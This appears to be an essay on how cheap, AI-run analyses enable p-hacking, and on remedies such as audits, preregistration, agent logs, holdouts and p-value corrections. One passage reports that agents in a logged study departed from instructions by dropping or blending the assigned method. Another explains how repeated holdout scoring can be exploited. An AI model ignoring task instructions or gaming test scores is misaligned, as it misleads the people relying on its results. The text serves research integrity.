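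Much of the disagreement with Dai and colleagues comes from what each model lets the receiver believe after an unexpected report. Arieli and Stewart's main result uses *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires beliefs to follow from the evidence only after reports that senders make in equilibrium. After any other report, the receiver may believe anything. In the example with small and large orders, the receiver could believe that the product is bad even after seeing an unexpected proof that it is good. The sender would then have no reason to look for a proof and would keep its payoff of 1.2.

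Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept evidence that rules out a bad product, even if nobody expected that evidence. The sender then gains by revealing good news, and the equilibrium with a payoff of 1.2 breaks down when the receiver is uncertain enough about the limit. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their result holds only under an extra condition. This condition matches the one in Dai and colleagues' model if the sender cares only about the receiver's action. It is met in the prosecutor and adoption examples, but not when the sender gets a small order and still wants a larger one.

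The stronger requirement is more convincing when proof is possible. Someone shown a computer-checked proof of a theorem has no good reason to conclude that the theorem is false. A fallible statistical test always leaves some doubt, and Arieli and Stewart note that their two equilibrium concepts coincide when all tests are like this. A receiver who sees an unexpected result from such a test might also reasonably suspect that the sender searched for longer.

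Arieli and Stewart's result also depends on the sender always having at least one test. In the adoption example, if there is even a small chance that the sender has none, it can't reach its full payoff. That payoff requires the receiver to adopt every good product, including those whose senders have no results to show. But if the receiver adopted after silence, senders with bad results would stay silent too.

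### Which limits could anyone check?

A known limit on trials helps a receiver more when the receiver also chooses the test. Suppose a benchmark's operator keeps the questions secret, allows each developer ten scored attempts on fresh questions, and sets a pass mark with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The operator can enforce this *query budget*, a limit on how many times someone can use a dataset or test, because it scores every attempt. If a developer reports one pass and hides the other nine scores, a receiver with a prior of 0.3 should raise its belief only to about 0.52. A developer with eight passes therefore has a good reason to show all ten scores.

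Query budgets can also work for confidential data that researchers may analyse only on the owner's computers. The owner can count queries if each one returns a single result, but has to count regressions if one query can return 200 of them. Once anyone can download the data, the budget no longer limits the search. For example, no owner could now count the analyses of the restaurant data from Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study.

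*Compute quotas*, which limit processing time, work much better for trials that need a lot of computation. A quota on a large cluster can stop a developer from training a frontier AI model many times over, but it can't do much about re-analysis, because an extra regression takes almost no computing time.

*Metered access* to an AI agent counts requests or the amount of text processed, which AI companies already do for billing. But one request can produce a program that runs 200 variants, and the customer can run that program on another computer. Customers could also divide the work among several companies' agents or use an open model on their own hardware. A provider could certify how much someone used its service, but not how many trials they ran, because that would require a log covering every place the trials could run.

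A limit on trials must also cover everyone who shares the sender's interest. If ten members of a trade association each get ten trials and only the luckiest member publishes, the association has really run 100 trials. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent trials, it will get at least one favourable result for a false claim 99.4% of the time, compared with 40% for a single member.

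## Can records, audits and fresh data make cheap results informative?

A limit on trials does little if the sender can run more of them on another computer. The receiver can instead allow any number of trials and restrict the sender in other ways, such as by choosing the test, requiring the sender to show every result, or insisting on data that the sender has never seen.

### When the receiver chooses the test

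Sekeres models an editor who receives a claim and then draws a few analyses at random from a fixed list of reasonable ones. The author, a referee or an AI agent runs them. The editor ignores the results that the author submitted, since a long enough search would have produced them anyway, and relies only on this *random audit*. If y of the r audited analyses are favourable, the log odds on the claim become

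$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + y\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (r-y)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The editor publishes if this is at least ln ℓ, where the editor gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses ℓ from publishing a false one.

With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, each favourable audit result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4.75. If the editor's prior is 10%, one favourable audit result raises it to 64%, and five out of five raise it to 99.999%. Five favourable results that the author picked from 200 analyses would raise it only to 10.2%. An editor who wants to be 90% sure can accept a claim with three favourable audit results out of five, which raise the 10% prior to 95%. True claims get at least three 94% of the time, and false ones 0.12% of the time.

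The size of the author's search appears nowhere in these calculations. To accept fewer than one false claim in 10,000, the editor can audit six analyses and require four favourable results, whether the author ran ten analyses or ten thousand. True claims still pass 90% of the time. More generally, if a share λ of the audited analyses must succeed, keeping false acceptances down to a share ε takes about

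$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda\ln\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}+(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}}$$

audits. (For the last example this gives about seven, slightly more than necessary.)

These figures assume independent analyses. If every analysis of a dataset gave the same answer, five passed audits would justify a belief of 64% instead of 99.999%. An audit can therefore rule out that the author picked an unusual analysis, but not that the data were a fluke.

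The author must not know in advance which analyses the editor will draw. If some analyses are more informative than others, the editor would like to audit those, but an author who can predict the choice will look for claims that pass those analyses. Sekeres therefore recommends giving every analysis on the list some chance of being drawn.

A random draw also protects honest authors. Even if a claim is true and each analysis has 80% power, 20 independent analyses will all succeed only about 1% of the time, so an auditor who looks for a failure will almost always find one.

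Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had AI agents look for weaknesses in this way. The agents checked 20 published studies that used a US cancer registry and reproduced 77% of 2,190 claims. For the 579 findings they could reproduce completely, they varied choices such as which patients to include and which statistical model to use. They flagged 55 findings where a change seemed to have a major effect on the conclusion. Medical experts reviewed ten of these flags and found that, in nine, the agents had not shown that a defensible alternative made an important difference. The tenth needed further review.

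An editor who automatically rejected papers after such a search would therefore reject many sound ones. Failing to reproduce a claim is also weak evidence against it, because data problems explained 60% of the failures and the agents' own mistakes explained another 11%.

### What belongs on the list?

An author who lists the analyses after seeing the results can leave out the unfavourable ones, and a random draw from the rest is still selected evidence. Sekeres therefore wants this list, the specification surface, to be written before anyone knows the results or produced by a procedure that others can check. It should include every choice of sample, outcome and control variables that a sceptical but reasonable reader would accept, and exclude analyses that answer a different question.

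The list for the subscription offer might include several ways of handling customers who cancel in the first month. An analysis of how much subscribers spend would not belong on it, because the offer could make customers cheaper to win without changing what they spend.

Such a list is hard to trust when the data already exist. The company has its customer records, so its agent could run all 200 variants in an afternoon, drop most of the unfavourable ones as unreasonable, and present the rest as a plan made in advance. The receiver would do better to have the list written by an outsider who knows the claim but hasn't seen the data.

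### Plans filed in advance

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments that use AI models as subjects. Researchers would record the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. They would also state how often they will retry a failed request and what they will do if the model refuses to answer. Researchers who test several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. Researchers could even register thousands of configurations at once, with a rule for combining their results.

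The plan can let decisions depend on early results, as long as it states the rule. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to giving the model more context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, and to using harder questions if it gets more than 90% right.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else then discourages a long search. She is responding to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. In their view, committing to a plan is worthwhile in ordinary experiments because each trial is expensive. Medical researchers already register plans for reviews of existing studies, even though they could redo those reviews as often as they liked.

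It is harder to deal with a researcher who runs the whole experiment in private and registers it once it works. If the model is the same and its answers aren't random, the official run will give the same results as the private one. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and must state that data collection has not begun. She accepts that researchers can lie, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

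With these questions, a sender can no longer hide earlier trials just by leaving them out, and would have to lie. A sender who hides results but never lies would have to give the true number of earlier trials, and the receiver could correct for it. A sender who is willing to lie is still unlikely to be caught if nobody else saw the private runs.

### Who keeps the log?

An automatic log would depend less on the researcher's honesty. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave an agent written instructions, a scoring program it was not allowed to change, and a single script it could edit. The agent changed the script, ran the scoring program, and kept the change only if the score improved. Each attempt, including those that failed or crashed, added a line to a log.

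The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. Three separate runs of Claude Code made 661 attempts, scored on data up to 2016. After the runs ended, Shin put together data for 2017 to 2025 and tested each run's final method on it. The table compares each method's typical forecast error with that of a simple average of the forecasts.

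| Run | Attempts | Error on the data used in the search | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three methods did much worse on the later data. Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 during the search but then did worse than the simple average. Even for Runs 1 and 2, the improvement was not statistically significant, because there were only 36 new quarters for testing.

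A reader can also use the log to find where each run departed from its instructions. Shin had told the agents to improve one particular method and not to combine it with others. Run 2 abandoned that method and ranked the forecasters instead, while Run 3 ended with a 70/30 blend of two methods.

Shin kept these logs, so readers have to trust that there were only three runs. A less honest researcher could start the same loop 20 times and publish only one log, even if that log was complete and accurate. Readers also can't fully check a published log without rerunning the discarded attempts, and Shin's public archive contains the logs and final scripts but not the full code history.

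A log, like a cap on trials, covers the whole search only if the sender can't run trials elsewhere. Requiring senders to announce each run before it starts would help somewhat, but a sender could find a good method in private and then hint at it in the announced run's instructions.

### Data that the sender has not seen

Shin's later data served as a *holdout*, data kept out of the search and used only to test its result. However long the search, a false claim has only a 5% chance of passing one new test with a 5% false-positive rate. With a prior of 0.1 and 80% power, passing a holdout test therefore raises the probability that the claim is true to 64%, the same as passing one audit. Passing a second test on another independent holdout would raise it to 97%, because fresh data, unlike re-analyses, don't share the original sample's chance patterns.

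The data have to be new to the agent as well as to the researcher. An agent with internet access could download the holdout data during the search. A language model may also have been trained on text about the holdout period, and a model from 2026 could easily have been trained on reports of economic growth in 2020. Shin therefore treats a good holdout result as a safeguard and not as proof.

Shin's rule is to score the holdout once, after the search has ended, because developers can learn something about the hidden data from every score. Suppose a developer submits 100 sets of random answers to a holdout of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The highest-scoring set will get about 54%, although random answers have a true accuracy of 50%.

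The developer can do better by using all the scores. The developer keeps each set that scored above 50% and reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%, so that each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not. The majority answer to each question across all 100 sets then scores about 60%. With 1,000 sets, the score rises to about 79%, but accuracy on new questions would still be 50%. An agent that adjusts its work after every score can make a holdout uninformative in much the same way without meaning to.

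The owner of a holdout can slow this down by reporting only whether a submission passed, or by replacing the questions regularly. If the sender holds the data, the receiver has to trust the sender's claim to have looked only once.

### A model that does not exist yet

When a language model supplies the data, a researcher can repeat the experiment at any time, so there may be no unseen data to wait for. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests waiting for a new model instead. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

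They tested the idea on two tasks where there was nothing to find. In the first, models decided whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when chatbots were not yet widely available. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful *hack* if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 cases for the diaries.

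Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven hacks had worked on the model released just before the registration, and only one of them worked on Grok.

To judge these numbers, we need to know how often a configuration works when nobody has searched for it. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid model-configuration pairs (24%) counted as hacks. A hack that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, so the search gave the researcher almost no advantage. The failure rate looks high mainly because the threshold was lenient. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. For the reviews, the search helped somewhat, because earlier hacks worked again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all configurations.

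A cunning researcher might register the configuration with the strongest result so far, or the one that had worked on the most models. Testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of such hacks. When all the models came from one company, it blocked at least half, though some of those comparisons involved very few cases. Testing on a new model does not seem to make true findings harder to confirm. When Thomas and colleagues created real differences by resampling the diaries, a new model confirmed them about as often as a repeat run with the old model did.

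The commitment is essential because, without it, a researcher could wait for a newer model and search again on that one. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

Private registrations could defeat the scheme, because a sender can register ten plans and publish only one that works. If each plan has an independent 27% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one will work. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry, AsPredicted, flags near-duplicate plans and another, OSF, makes plans public after a delay. These rules help only if someone checks for the unpublished plans.

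The wait itself helps by slowing down repeated attempts. In the study, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. Suppose a sender registers one plan at a time, uses a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and starts again after each failure. Getting a false claim to pass would take 20 releases on average, or about ten months at the pace of releases in the study, whereas the same search might take ten minutes without the rule.

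### Correcting the result afterwards

Many analyses use old data and have no registered plan. Gunsilius and colleagues found that asking the agent how many tests it ran, then correcting the p-value for that number, doesn't work well. In the minimum-wage exercise, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications. A standard correction for that many tests raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. Yet the 26 specifications didn't cover everything Sol might have reported. When the researchers gave it random subsamples of the restaurants, between 25% and 36% of its runs chose an analysis that was not among them.

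Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice depends on the results. This is possible because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it did before. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and returns a result, its p-value u, and the code for the analysis.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the participants each time, and run the agent's code on every one. They separate the subsamples where the p-value is u or lower from those where it is higher.
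3. They give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each, and every copy chooses its own analysis.
4. Each copy describes its analysis, then compares it with the original one and reports whether they match.
5. The researchers calculate how often the copies chose the original analysis on the favourable subsamples (a₁) and on the others (a₀), and correct the p-value.

The corrected p-value is

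$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

The corrected p-value is the chance of a p-value this low if there is no effect, counting only the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent picks the analysis equally often in favourable subsamples and in the others, the correction changes nothing. GPT-6-Luna picked its minimum-wage analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so its p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.043. For the job programme with no effects, the rates were 10.1% and about 0.3%, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to roughly 0.25.

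The correction removed nearly all of the excess false positives. Luna had reported a significant effect for 98.0% of the simulated programmes that had none, while the corrected test found one for 5.1%. For the published experiments with random treatment labels, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. The result for the simulated programmes took 640 reruns of the agent per analysis. In 19 of the 99 analyses, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any rerun, in which case the method treats the finding as not significant.

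Some true effects disappear too. The table shows how often different tests detected an effect when the simulated programme really did raise employment.

| Test | Rise of 6.2 percentage points | Rise of 9.6 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected test | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| The agent's chosen analysis, on new data | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| An employment test fixed in advance | 78.8% | 99.0% |

A new dataset of the same size is therefore better than the correction, which is most useful when collecting new data isn't feasible. The correction doesn't yet cover time series, such as a country's growth figures, where observations depend on one another.

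The method works only if the agent describes its own analysis accurately, makes much the same choices on a small sample as on the full data, and returns to the original analysis often enough for the researchers to compare the two rates. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" can lead to so many different analyses that the agent hardly ever returns to the original one.

It also requires that nobody revised the prompt after seeing the results, and a sender can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a sender tries 20 prompts on a worthless claim, corrects each result and submits the best one. If the corrected results were independent, at least one would be significant 64% of the time. Rerunning the agent with the winning prompt would not reveal the other 19. A journal could ask authors to register the prompt and the version of the agent before they get the data, and then run the correction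 itself. This would restrict authors less than ordinary preregistration, because the agent could still explore the data before choosing an analysis.

A quicker check is whether the agent reaches the same conclusion after small, reasonable changes to its input. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose two such checks, which test whether an agent can tell a real pattern from noise. They tried the checks with OpenAI's Codex on 11 real datasets. For six of them, a positive conclusion was not well supported, even though a single run might have produced one. Codex's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

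### When the sender searches for a claim

All these measures take the claim as given, so Sekeres's warning about senders who try many claims also applies to them. An agent could study the subscription offer, a loyalty scheme and a hundred other ideas, and report the one that looks best.

Suppose the sender tries J false claims, each with its own list of M independent analyses, and the editor accepts a claim if at least h of them are favourable. The chance that at least one false claim passes is

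$$1-\left(1-\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(M,\alpha)\ge h]\right)^J,$$

where Bin(M, α) is the number of analyses that come out favourable by luck.

If the editor requires six favourable results out of 20 and the false-positive rate is 5%, a sender who tries 10,000 false claims has a 96% chance of finding at least one that passes. Requiring eight favourable results would cut this chance to 2.8%, and a true claim tested at 80% power would still nearly always pass.

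This remedy also depends on the analyses being independent. If the 20 analyses of each claim always agree, every false claim has a 5% chance of passing the whole list. A sender who tries 50 unrelated false claims then has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes, even if the editor requires all 20 results to be favourable. A random audit doesn't help, because the sender has already run the list and knows that its chosen claim will pass.

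A registry of hypotheses could show the editor how many claims the sender had considered. If a sender registered 50 claims and reported one, the editor could divide the significance level by 50, much as geneticists divided theirs by a million. Sekeres describes an idealised registry with a finite number of hypotheses, a fixed list of tests for each, and audit rules set in advance. The game between authors and editors has an equilibrium in this case, but only because the model assumes that someone has already chosen the hypotheses and tests.

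Senders could get around a real registry in several ways. A sender could search existing data first and register only the best claim. Ten companies with the same interest could register five claims each, so that none seemed to have searched much. An agent could also fill a free registry with every idea it can generate, and the editor would then have to lower the prior. A fee or quota on registration might discourage such flooding.

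Authors would also adapt to the registry's rules. For example, if an editor requires every listed analysis to succeed, authors have a reason to register claims whose listed analyses they have already run. Sekeres does not solve the full game, in which authors choose both the claims and the lists of analyses with the editor's rule in mind.

Registration is easiest to enforce when the data do not exist yet. A drug company that registers a trial before enrolling patients can't have seen the results, and it would have to pay for another trial to test another claim. When the data are already public, a dated plan can't prove that the sender hadn't looked at them before writing it.
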